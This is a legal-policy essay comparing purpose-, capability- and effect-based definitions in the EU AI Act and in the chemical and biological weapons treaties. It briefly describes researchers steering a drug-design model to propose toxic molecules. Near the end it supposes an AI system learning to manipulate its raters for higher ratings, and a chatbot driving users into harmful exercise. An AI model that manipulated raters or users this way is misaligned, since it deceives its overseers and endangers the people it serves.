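# Purpose-Based and Capability-Based Definitions in Bans on Dangerous AI Uses

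## What a ban can be tied to: purpose, capability or effect

A law on dangerous technology can define what it forbids by purpose, capability or effect. A purpose-based definition depends on what someone intends a thing for, whatever the thing is. A capability-based definition depends on a property that someone can measure or look up in a list, such as the ability to perform some task in a test or the amount of computing used to build the thing. An effect-based definition depends on the harm the thing causes or can foreseeably cause, whatever anyone intended. The choice is older than AI. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) had to outlaw weapons made from dual-use materials, which have legitimate uses in medicine and industry as well as harmful ones.

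Lawmakers now face the same choice with AI. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses began to apply in February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026). The Act mixes kinds of definition, even within a single clause. Its first prohibition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter II*, covers manipulative techniques deployed "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Either the purpose or the effect is enough.

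### One image editor, three bans

Take an image editor that can undress photographs. A user uploads a picture of a clothed person, and the software returns a realistic nude picture with the same face. A legislator could ban it in one sentence, in any of these ways:

- By purpose: "No one may supply or use an image editor in order to make nude pictures of real people without their consent."
- By capability: "No one may supply an image editor that is able to make a realistic nude picture of an identifiable person."
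- By effect: "No one may supply an image editor that makes, or will foreseeably make, nude pictures of real people without their consent."

All three catch an app whose advertisements promise to undress anyone, provided the app works. They part company on nearly everything else.

| Product | Purpose ban | Capability ban | Effect ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing photographs, which works | In breach | In breach | In breach |
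| App advertised for the same thing, with output too crude to recognise anyone | In breach | Lawful | Lawful |
| General photo editor without filters, which some users turn on strangers | Supplier lawful, those users in breach | Supplier in breach | Supplier in breach |
| The same editor with filters that reliably refuse such requests | Lawful | Depends on what the regulator tests | Lawful |
| Medical simulator that shows a consenting patient's body | Lawful | In breach | Lawful |

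Unfiltered general image editors have caused trouble in practice. JURIST reports that a loophole in new image-editing tools for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make obscene images of innocent people. If a company offers such a tool for ordinary editing, a ban based only on purpose covers the users who abuse it but not the company.

The gap is visible in the AI Act's terms. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider gives for it in instructions, marketing and technical documentation, so a system whose provider never advertises abuse has, on paper, no abusive purpose. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in the course of a personal, non-professional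 activity. This wide exception covers someone who uses AI at home, for private reasons, to make a nude image from a neighbour's photograph. That person is not a deployer and can be reached only under other criminal and privacy law.

A capability ban closes the gap on suppliers but also bans the medical simulator. The EU rejected that option when it legislated on this kind of software in 2026. The recitals (explanatory statements at the front of an EU law) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* specify that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved, and they allow for consensual try-on apps and simulated mammograms. A capability ban also requires a decision about what to test, because a regulator will find the forbidden ability in the bare model underneath the filtered editor but not in the finished product with its filters on.

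An effect ban avoids both of these problems, but it invites disputes over the word "foreseeably". No filter is perfect, and if one request in ten million gets through, a strict reading outlaws every image editor on sale. The drafters therefore have to add a standard of reasonable precautions, and someone has to decide what is reasonable. Dropping "foreseeably" and requiring actual harm would make the ban much easier to apply, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed. The EU's ban combines a purpose test with a test of foreseeable results. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

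### Prohibitions and triggers

A legal definition can set out a prohibition, which forbids the thing defined, or a trigger, which leaves it lawful but imposes duties such as testing, reporting or notification. Most of the compute thresholds that come up in debates about dangerous AI are triggers.

Compute here means the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach it in a little under twelve days.

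The European Commission's *Article 51* covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into many different systems. Once the training of such a model has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the EU AI Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models in existence. A model with these capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk" and faces "stricter regulatory controls", in the words of IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require the developer to stop training the model or withdraw it from sale. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

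A threshold of this kind can tolerate much more error than a treaty ban can, so it is misleading to ask which is the better definition. Suppose a threshold catches ten models, of which one is dangerous. If it only triggers testing, nine developers run some unnecessary tests, whereas a ban would prohibit nine harmless products. A measure that is far too crude for deciding what to outlaw can therefore still work well for deciding whom to inspect.

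A fairer comparison is between two parts of the chemical treaty. Its text, on the website of the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty), bans toxic chemicals according to purpose. It also refers to Schedules, which are lists of chemicals singled out "for the application of verification measures" and are the counterpart of a compute threshold. A poison on none of these lists is still a chemical weapon if someone holds it for use as one.

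Triggers don't have to depend on capability, either. Under the AI Act, part of a product can count as a "safety component", which is one step towards being classed as high-risk and subject to the duties that follow. The amended definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and also components whose failure would endanger health and safety. It therefore combines a purpose test with an effect test, and neither requires measuring what the component can do. How a law defines something is a separate choice from whether the law bans it or only attaches duties to it.

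### Two ways to write a purpose rule

A purpose rule can forbid everything except a list of permitted purposes, as the weapons treaties do, or permit everything except a list of forbidden ones, as most AI prohibitions do.

The chemical treaty works in steps. Its starting point is any chemical that can, through its action on life processes, cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. As the OPCW text has it, the permitted purposes are:

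- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Arms-control lawyers call this rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention the general purpose criterion, and the Biological Weapons Convention has its own version. The chemical rule first covers substances by what they can do, such as cause death, regardless of who holds them. It then exempts those held for permitted purposes.

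Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, prohibits a list of named practices, including manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, scoring them on their social behaviour, and predicting crimes solely from a person's profile. It defines some of these practices by their purpose and others by their effect. The article does not prohibit a practice that matches no entry on the list, although other laws may still forbid it.

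If a chemist invents a poison tomorrow for use in war, it will be a chemical weapon from its first synthesis, without any amendment to the treaty. But a new abuse of AI is not banned until the legislature adds it to the law. For example, the original Article 5 did not name undressing software. The 2026 regulation added it, citing in its recitals the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption. The ban began to apply 28 months after the Act entered into force.

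AI laws should not simply copy the treaties, because the class of things they would forbid by default is too broad. Chemicals that can kill or injure invite suspicion, and even so the chemical weapons treaty needed the catch-all "other peaceful purposes" to keep ordinary industry lawful. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes spam filters and film recommendations. Forbidding all of that by default, and then listing what is allowed, would put every harmless new use in doubt in order to catch the rare harmful one. A catch-all for peaceful purposes would keep the harmless new uses lawful, but the law would then rely almost entirely on that catch-all to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

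The forbid-by-default form looks more workable for a narrow slice of AI. A law could, for example, forbid systems that design new toxic molecules except for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The EU's ban on undressing software partly takes this form. Within the small domain of realistic intimate images of identifiable people, it forbids generation without explicit consent, and the drafters had to write exceptions for the lawful cases.

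### Rules, standards and the number of cases

Lawmakers must also decide how precise to make any of these definitions and who should fill in the details. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow, gives an economic analysis of that choice which applies well beyond AI. Kaplow calls a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, and a standard if an adjudicator settles it afterwards. For example, "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

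Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to do the research and make the decisions in advance. Standards tend to take more work each time they are used, because people deciding how to act must guess what a court or regulator will think, and the court or regulator must then work it out. A rule is written once but saves work each time it is used, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how often it will be used.

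The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a precise rule about image editors, with a tested list of forbidden functions, costs €5 million to write, and that checking one product against it costs €2,000. A general standard ("no unreasonably dangerous image editors") costs €500,000 to write, but each check needs lawyers and expert witnesses, and comes to €20,000. With *n* products to check, the totals are:

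- rule: 5,000,000 + 2,000*n*
- standard: 500,000 + 20,000*n*

The totals are equal when 18,000*n* = 4,500,000, which is at 250 products. With 40 products, the standard is cheaper, at €1.3 million against €5.08 million for the rule. With 2,000 products, the rule is cheaper, at €9 million against €40.5 million for the standard.

Now suppose that those 2,000 checks are spread over ten years and that the technology keeps moving, so that lawmakers have to write the rule afresh from time to time at the full €5 million. With seven writings in the decade, the rule costs €39 million and still comes out slightly ahead. With eight it costs €44 million and loses. A rule in a fast-moving field can lose its advantage even when the cases are plentiful. (The example is generous to the standard in one respect, since it assumes that nobody ever has to revise the guidance that courts and regulators build up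 around it.)

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as the law wants when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small software company will probably check a list if that costs €2,000, but it may well guess if it would need a €20,000 legal opinion. But rules have a familiar weakness, which is that they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

Precision is a separate question from the choice between rules and standards, though people often confuse the two. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour separately from when that detail is decided. A speed rule can be a single limit or a table of limits by road, vehicle and weather, and a court applying a standard of "reasonable speed" can likewise draw crude or fine distinctions.

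Capability tests correspond only roughly to rules, and purpose and effect tests only roughly to standards. A purpose test based on the provider's own marketing is fairly close to a rule, because the provider can check that marketing before launch. A capability test can be a standard, and Article 51 contains both kinds. Its standard puts a model in the systemic-risk class if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show high-impact capabilities, which leaves much to be decided later. Its 10^25 figure is closer to a rule, because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed it. The EU has also accepted that the figure will need updating. Recital 111 describes it as an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

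## The weapons treaties' case for defining by purpose

Around 2000, a committee of the British Parliament took evidence on how well the treaties against chemical and biological weapons were working. Julian Perry Robinson, who had trained in chemistry and law and had studied these weapons since the 1960s, submitted a memorandum. He and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had founded the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological arms control. In *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, he wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention is "not in fact a prohibition of chemical weapons at all". On his reading, it prohibits using chemicals for particular purposes.

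He gave two reasons why the negotiators chose purposes over substances. Many chemicals are equally useful in peace and war, so a ban on the chemicals themselves could have harmed "activities on which the well-being of society depended". And if the treaty had only listed poisons, scientists would sooner or later have developed a weapon that wasn't on the list, leaving the treaty tied to "the technology of its birth-time".

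He thought the treaties' main functions were to assert a norm against acquiring these weapons, to reaffirm an ancient taboo on poison and disease in war, and to give other states something to rally around when a government breaks the rules. A purpose rule also serves these functions better than a list. The taboo is against poisoning people, and under a purpose rule a government that did so with a new compound could not defend itself by saying the compound wasn't listed in an annex.

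### The wording of the biological treaty

The chemical negotiators copied the idea from the Biological Weapons Convention, as Perry Robinson noted. Under Article I of that treaty, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain:

- germs, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", unless a peaceful purpose (the text names "prophylactic" and "protective" ones) justifies both the type and the quantity
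- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict

The article applies without listing specific germs, so it covers anthrax, a plant poison such as ricin, and a virus that someone builds from scratch next year. Each is lawful only if it has a peaceful justification. "Prophylactic" refers to preventing disease, as vaccines do, and "protective" refers to things like masks and detectors.

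The drafters chose justification as the test and did not use the word "intend". Justification depends on the holder's circumstances as well as the holder's state of mind. A ministry that claims to have grown a culture for vaccine research has to explain how the strain it chose and the number of litres it grew fit that purpose.

### The wording of the chemical treaty

Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the OPCW text, defines chemical weapons as three things: toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to make them), munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. These count as chemical weapons "together or separately", so a state can't escape the ban by storing its poison and its empty shells in different depots.

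The general purpose criterion appears only in Article II(1)(a), which covers chemicals. The drafters used a design test for shells and equipment, presumably because a gas shell has no civilian use and an inspector can learn most of what matters by looking at it, whereas a drum of chemicals may look the same whatever its owner plans.

Article II(1)(a) covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors by default. A chemical is toxic if it can harm people or animals through its action on life processes, with no minimum potency and regardless of its origin or method of production. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, "by whatever method". The main exclusions from the definition of toxic chemicals are explosives that kill by blast, because they don't act on life processes, and chemicals that harm only crops.

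The exception for permitted purposes applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A company that means no harm still falls outside the exception if it has stockpiled far more of a poison than its business could use.

Article II(9) explicitly limits two of its permitted purposes. Protective purposes must be "directly related" to protection, and military purposes must not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, so a poisonous rocket fuel can qualify. "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" has no comparable limit, and the longest argument over the criterion has been about that phrase.

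### The "types and quantities" test

A rule that depended on intention alone would be hard to apply, because any holder can claim a good one. The types and quantities test lets an inspector check the claim by comparing what the holder has with what the stated purpose would need.

Chlorine shows how this works, since waterworks use it to disinfect water but armies have also gassed people with it. A hypothetical town treats 20 million litres of water a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 40 kilograms a day. Its waterworks keeps 1.2 tonnes in cylinders, enough for 30 days. This chlorine is not a chemical weapon, because its purpose is peaceful, waterworks normally use this type, and a month's reserve is an ordinary quantity.

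A militia buys another 1.2 tonnes of chlorine from the same supplier, in identical cylinders, and plans to release it upwind of a village. That chlorine is a chemical weapon from the moment the militia acquires it for that purpose.

Suppose the militia says the chlorine is for disinfecting a well. If the well serves 500 people who each use 50 litres a day, treating those 25,000 litres takes 50 grams of chlorine a day. The stock would last 24,000 days, or almost 66 years, which is enough to reject the claim without direct evidence of the commander's intent.

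The "types" half of the test deals with substances that don't fit the purpose in any amount. A waterworks has no use for a nerve agent, so even one gram in its store would fail the test. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks might well need that gram, and would fail only if its stock were far larger than mask testing could explain.

The test is weakest where a holder legitimately needs a large amount of the material. If the manager of a waterworks decides to poison the town, the chlorine there becomes a weapon even though its type, amount and location are unchanged, so an inspector who counts cylinders would not detect the change.

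The drafters used numerical limits where they thought such limits would work. In the same article, the definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants with an annual capacity below 1 tonne. It also excludes plants that make the chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, at no more than 3 per cent of total output, provided they are open to declaration and inspection. The definition of the weapon itself has no numerical limit, and a single limit would be unlikely to suit both the waterworks and the mask laboratory.

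National authorities, rather than the OPCW, have the main responsibility for applying the criterion, because the OPCW's routine inspections follow the treaty's lists of chemicals. Perry Robinson called the criterion "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty" but neither easy nor costless to implement. He thought no other country matched Britain's efforts, yet the British authority's annual report for 1998 didn't expressly mention the criterion.

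The Harvard Sussex Program nevertheless wanted to extend the criterion from states to individuals. It drafted a convention, using definitions from the two weapons treaties, that would make work on these weapons an international crime, as earlier conventions had done for hijacking, hostage-taking and torture. Criminal courts are arguably better placed than arms inspectors to apply a purpose test, since they routinely decide questions of intent.

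### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that tests the claim that the treaties are future-proof. Urbina and Ekins worked at a small American drug-discovery company that had a commercial model for proposing new molecules as possible medicines. The model normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but for the experiment the researchers set it to propose them instead.

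In less than six hours, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target score. Some were known chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Many others were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules or use software to work out how to make them.

All of these toxicities are therefore predictions, though such predictions can be accurate. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a working group on AI, cites a different prediction method that averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, compared with 81 per cent reproducibility for the animal tests. But even at that accuracy, a list of 40,000 molecules would contain many mistakes, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or impossible to make.

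A ban that only listed substances would cope badly with this. The officials maintaining the list could add all 40,000 molecules, but most are untested, some are probably harmless, and a second run might produce thousands more. If they instead waited for laboratory evidence, they could not list a poison until someone had made it.

The general purpose criterion needs no change to cover these molecules. If one is toxic and a person makes it to hurt people, it is a chemical weapon. It doesn't matter that software proposed the structure, because the definition applies regardless of a chemical's origin or method of production.

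How the treaty applies is less clear before anyone makes a chemical. A file of molecular structures is not a toxic chemical in any quantity. The treaty forbids "developing" chemical weapons as well as producing them, but Article II defines production, processing and consumption but not development. Even so, a group that ran the same search to choose a poison for an attack would have trouble arguing that this wasn't development. Urbina and colleagues did not violate the treaty on any reading, because they ran the search to warn others about misuse, which is a research purpose and arguably a protective one.

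The AI model itself seems to fall outside the definition. Software is not a toxic chemical, and a program for designing molecules is not equipment for use directly with chemical munitions. So the purpose definition can cover new toxic chemicals that AI systems propose, but it doesn't regulate the systems. To control them, a legislature would have to write a separate law, even if it borrowed the treaty's form.

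An AI law that borrowed from the weapons treaties would have good reason to borrow their purpose test too. The OPCW's working group recommends that the organisation's staff explore AI tools for mapping chemicals related to known warfare agents, including routes to those agents that use unlisted ingredients, so that detectors and protective measures can be prepared before an attack. This is close to what Urbina and colleagues did, and a law against any model able to propose new poisons would forbid it. A purpose rule would allow the OPCW's work while still prohibiting a terrorist group from doing the same work to prepare an attack.

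### What the OPCW's working group concluded

The OPCW's Director-General set up the working group on AI for one year, 2025, with 15 members from universities, industry, the armed forces and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its report came out in March 2026 with 16 recommendations. None proposes changing the Convention's definitions, and the group didn't address whether those definitions still suffice.

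That silence should not be read as an endorsement, because nobody had asked the group about definitions. Its terms of reference covered technical progress, signs of misuse, verification, existing safeguards and the OPCW's own use of AI. In their presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), the Scientific Advisory Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, described the analysis as "policy-neutral" and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

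The gaps in coverage that worried the group were in the treaty's lists. It noted that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be about as lethal yet fall outside current controls, and it warned of "blind spots" where someone could work around the Schedules. It did not report any chemical that a person could hold for use as a weapon without breaching Article II. This is some evidence for the purpose definition, though weaker than a direct finding would have been.

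The group also relied on purpose to describe misuse of AI. Its proposed warning signs include acquiring or synthesizing toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", requesting designs for highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose", and working fast on new ingredients without a clear commercial or research justification. An honest chemist might also do these things, so the group treats them as suspicious only when a justification is missing. Possible safeguards for companies that sell chemical-design software include checking a customer's identity and, where appropriate, stated affiliation and purpose.

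The report describes a more serious problem for the types and quantities test. A would-be poisoner used to need years of practical skill, a laboratory and a supply of ingredients, all of which left traces. AI planning tools can now replace some of that skill. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet, let a person design a chemical in one place and have a machine make it in another. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories. It concluded that monitoring based on purchases of chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture" when customers combine these services with AI design tools.

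An inspector can compare a stock of chlorine with what a town needs to treat its water, but nobody has a similar way to judge how many searches for toxic molecules a pesticide company needs, especially when a design session leaves only a file. The working group suggested looking for telltale patterns of use, such as repeated or escalating high-risk queries, anonymous access to sensitive tools, and rapid redesign of new ingredients. It recommended that the OPCW develop a list of indicators, perhaps through workshops with experts from member states. Until someone builds up that knowledge, the criterion will legally cover AI-assisted weapons work, but inspectors will find it harder to apply there than to chemical stocks.

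### Can a state stretch "law enforcement"?

The main objection to a purpose rule is that its exceptions can permit what the rule was meant to ban. A state that wants a forbidden chemical has no need to hide it if it can describe its aim as one the treaty allows. Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a Harvard Sussex Program statement to the treaty's member states, called one version of this danger "creeping legitimisation". He warned that, without careful oversight, some AI applications may make permitted and prohibited activities harder to tell apart and gradually make borderline practices seem normal.

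The dispute over law enforcement shows how that can happen. The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects which pass soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but Article I(5) bars armies from using them as a method of warfare (text reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre). But the treaty exempts law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that law enforcement is the wider category. The text does not indicate which other chemicals the police may use, or on whom.

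The question became urgent in October 2002, when Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol based on fentanyl, an opioid that acts on the central nervous system, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemical.

The criterion doesn't clearly settle the case. The aerosol was a toxic chemical, since the treaty's definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. Its users could argue that ending a hostage-taking on their own territory is law enforcement. But the two sides could still disagree about whether the type and quantity of chemical were consistent with that purpose. Supporters of such weapons saw an alternative to a gun battle. Critics replied that an anaesthetist adjusts the dose for one patient and monitors their breathing, while an aerosol in a crowded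 hall gives a child near the vent a far higher dose than a large man at the back. On that view, no chemical of this type is consistent with law enforcement in any quantity.

Critics also feared that the exemption, if it held, would let a state openly assemble most of a chemical weapons programme. A police force allowed to use aerosolised sedatives would also be allowed to develop them, stockpile them and build devices to spread them. An army could later use the same stocks and devices.

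After Australia, Switzerland, the United States and others pressed for a common position, the Conference of the States Parties, the treaty's main decision-making body, decided in December 2021 that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. A state can therefore no longer rely on the law enforcement exemption to hold such a chemical for use as a police aerosol. Under Article II(1)(a), a chemical held for that use is a weapon, but hospitals can still hold the same drug for surgery.

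The decision fixes only part of the problem, and it came 19 years after the Moscow siege. It covers only aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so a state could reopen the argument with a substance that incapacitates people in some other way. It is also an agreed understanding, which the Conference adopted by vote over the opposition of Russia and several other states, and not a formal amendment, which a single vote against would have blocked. Those states can still argue that a majority has no power to narrow a permission in the treaty's text.

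The member states also made the repair by naming two properties, how a chemical acts on the body and how its user delivers it, instead of trying to write a better definition of law enforcement. This has an advantage if AI tools improve, because the understanding makes no exception for safer products. It would still rule out police use of a sedative aerosol even if someone announced that a model had designed one with a comfortable margin of safety.

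The episode counts less against purpose definitions than it might seem to, because the failure was in one loosely worded permission in the chemical treaty. A list of banned substances would have had the same trouble, since a ban on fentanyl needs an exception for hospitals, and someone then has to decide what counts as medical use. The drafters also had an alternative in the Biological Weapons Convention, which contains no law enforcement exemption. Under that treaty, a state that wanted to use a germ or toxin for policing would have to argue that this was a "peaceful" purpose.

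In an AI ban that follows the treaties' form, legislators are most likely to grant exceptions for "research", "security" and "law enforcement", and all three terms can be stretched. Each exception would need a limit in the text, like the words "directly related" in the chemical treaty's permission for protective work. The law would also need to give some body the power to rule on doubtful cases sooner than that treaty's members did.

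## AI laws that forbid by purpose or intent

The view in AI policy closest to the weapons treaties' approach is that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. Its best-known supporters are computer scientists, founders and investors. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in 2023, the computer scientist compared AI with electricity and the internet, which have too many uses to list easily. Perry Robinson had made a similar point about chemicals, where a ban on the material itself could have greatly harmed society.

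Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules for AI models would weaken competition and leave consumers with fewer products to choose from, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while a startup can't. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial stake in how AI is regulated. He cites the internet as a precedent, since American lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email but held people responsible for how they used them.

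Perault also argues that blame belongs with the person who misuses a tool. If one person attacks another with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't impose special rules on hammer manufacturers. Rules on how developers build models would not change whether a fraudster is liable for fraud, so he would rather enforce existing law and train prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) likens capability rules to imprisoning people for what they might do.

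The DEFIANCE Act, a US bill, targets people who make and distribute intimate images of others without consent. Ng praised it for aiming at an application of AI. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out that the bill treats someone who uses an image generator the same as someone who draws the picture in Microsoft Paint. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted by Willison (2024), warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make them. He wanted rules for high-risk uses instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

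American state legislators mostly seem to agree, at least in practice. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most of the bills do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

The analogies are weaker than they seem. Governments regulate how manufacturers make cars, medicines and explosives, as well as how people use them, because a careful manufacturer can prevent harm that punishing users afterwards would not undo. Some AI systems are probably more like hammers and others more like medicines. Stoica's comparison with prison counts against banning models based on their capabilities, but much less against using capabilities to trigger a duty to test, which is closer to a driving test than to a prison sentence.

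The argument from blame assumes a wrongdoer, such as a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud. But a chatbot might talk a user into hurting himself when neither the user nor the company set out to cause that. Whether a law on "uses" covers this case depends on how it defines a forbidden use. The EU and Texas both list forbidden uses, but their laws differ on whether anyone has to intend the harm.

### What the EU's eight original prohibitions depend on

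Article 5 of the AI Act originally had eight prohibitions, lettered (a) to (h), and the 2026 amendment added two on sexual images. In the official text from the Council of the European Union, the prohibitions differ widely in what a regulator has to show.

| Point | Practice | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people | Technique, plus an objective or effect, plus actual or likely significant harm |
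| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Exploiting a listed vulnerability, plus an objective or effect, plus actual or likely significant harm |
| (c) | Social scoring | Function (scoring people over time), plus an effect (bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context) |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Function, plus method (relying solely on profiling or personality traits) |
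| (e) | Building facial recognition databases | Function, plus technique (untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage) |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions | Function in a setting (workplaces and education), with an exception for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting people by their biometric data | Function (deducing race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation) |
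| (h) | Identifying people remotely in real time by their biometric data | Function in a setting (public places), plus a purpose (law enforcement), with three exceptions |

Of the eight prohibitions in Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act, only points (a) and (b) mention an objective of influencing people harmfully, and both also cover systems that have that effect without the objective. None of the eight requires the regulator to prove malice.

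Points (d) to (g) forbid putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". Here "purpose" means the job the system does, whatever the motive behind it. For example, a call centre manager might install software to detect boredom from workers' faces, so that bored workers can be offered more interesting work. The call centre would still break the rule in point (f), despite the manager's good motive, because boredom is neither a medical nor a safety matter.

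Point (h) comes closest to a purpose definition, although the purpose it names, law enforcement, is perfectly respectable. It works like a small version of the chemical weapons treaty. Police may not use live biometric identification in public places except for a listed objective:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack
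- finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The use must also be strictly necessary, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, the use can begin before approval if approval is requested within 24 hours. The treaty's permission for "law enforcement" lacks these limits. A shop that uses the same cameras on its customers is subject to data protection law instead of point (h).

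Prohibitions that depend on the setting are difficult for some providers, because a company that sells general emotion-recognition software may not know where its customers use it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days after the prohibitions began to apply, state that the provider should rule out forbidden uses in its terms, explain them in its instructions, and act if it learns that a customer is misusing the product. An employer who ignores those terms breaches the prohibition, whatever the contract allows.

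The guidelines also narrow the exception for private use. In the European Commission's view, criminal activity is never purely personal, even if nobody profits from it. Where making a nude image of a neighbour is a crime, someone who uses AI to make one would therefore count as a deployer.

### "With the objective, or the effect"

A practice falls under point (a) only if it meets four conditions together:

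1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques (ones beyond a person's conscious awareness) or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
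4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) covers exploiting a vulnerability instead of using the techniques, and it drops the words about informed decisions. According to the Commission, it omits these words because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions.

Intent could matter at three stages here: a company might choose a manipulative technique, want to distort people's behaviour, and want to hurt them. Under Recital 29, a company can be in breach without meaning to hurt anyone, as long as its manipulative or exploitative practice causes the harm. The words "or the effect" mean that the company doesn't have to want to distort behaviour either.

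The word "purposefully" in the text applies to the choice of technique. The European Commission reads it to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, even if no human chose those techniques. For example, a system might pick up manipulation from its training data, or learn that manipulating the people who rate its answers earns higher ratings. The Commission would not count incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

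This reading stretches the text. A company facing a fine could argue that "purposefully" must mean something, and that a technique nobody chose cannot be purposeful. The guidelines are not binding, so the company could take that argument to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation is final.

The Commission's reading of "objective" is easier to defend because it separates the objective from the intended purpose that the provider states on paper. A provider that designs a chatbot to flash hidden images at users so that they make ruinous purchases will not disclose that objective in the manual.

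Under the effect branch, the distortion need not have happened yet. A regulator needs a plausible causal link and good reason to think the system can distort behaviour. In one of the guidelines' examples, a chatbot sold to promote a healthy lifestyle exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise hard without rest or water. If some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and have heart attacks, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions, the chatbot is illegal despite the provider's good intentions.

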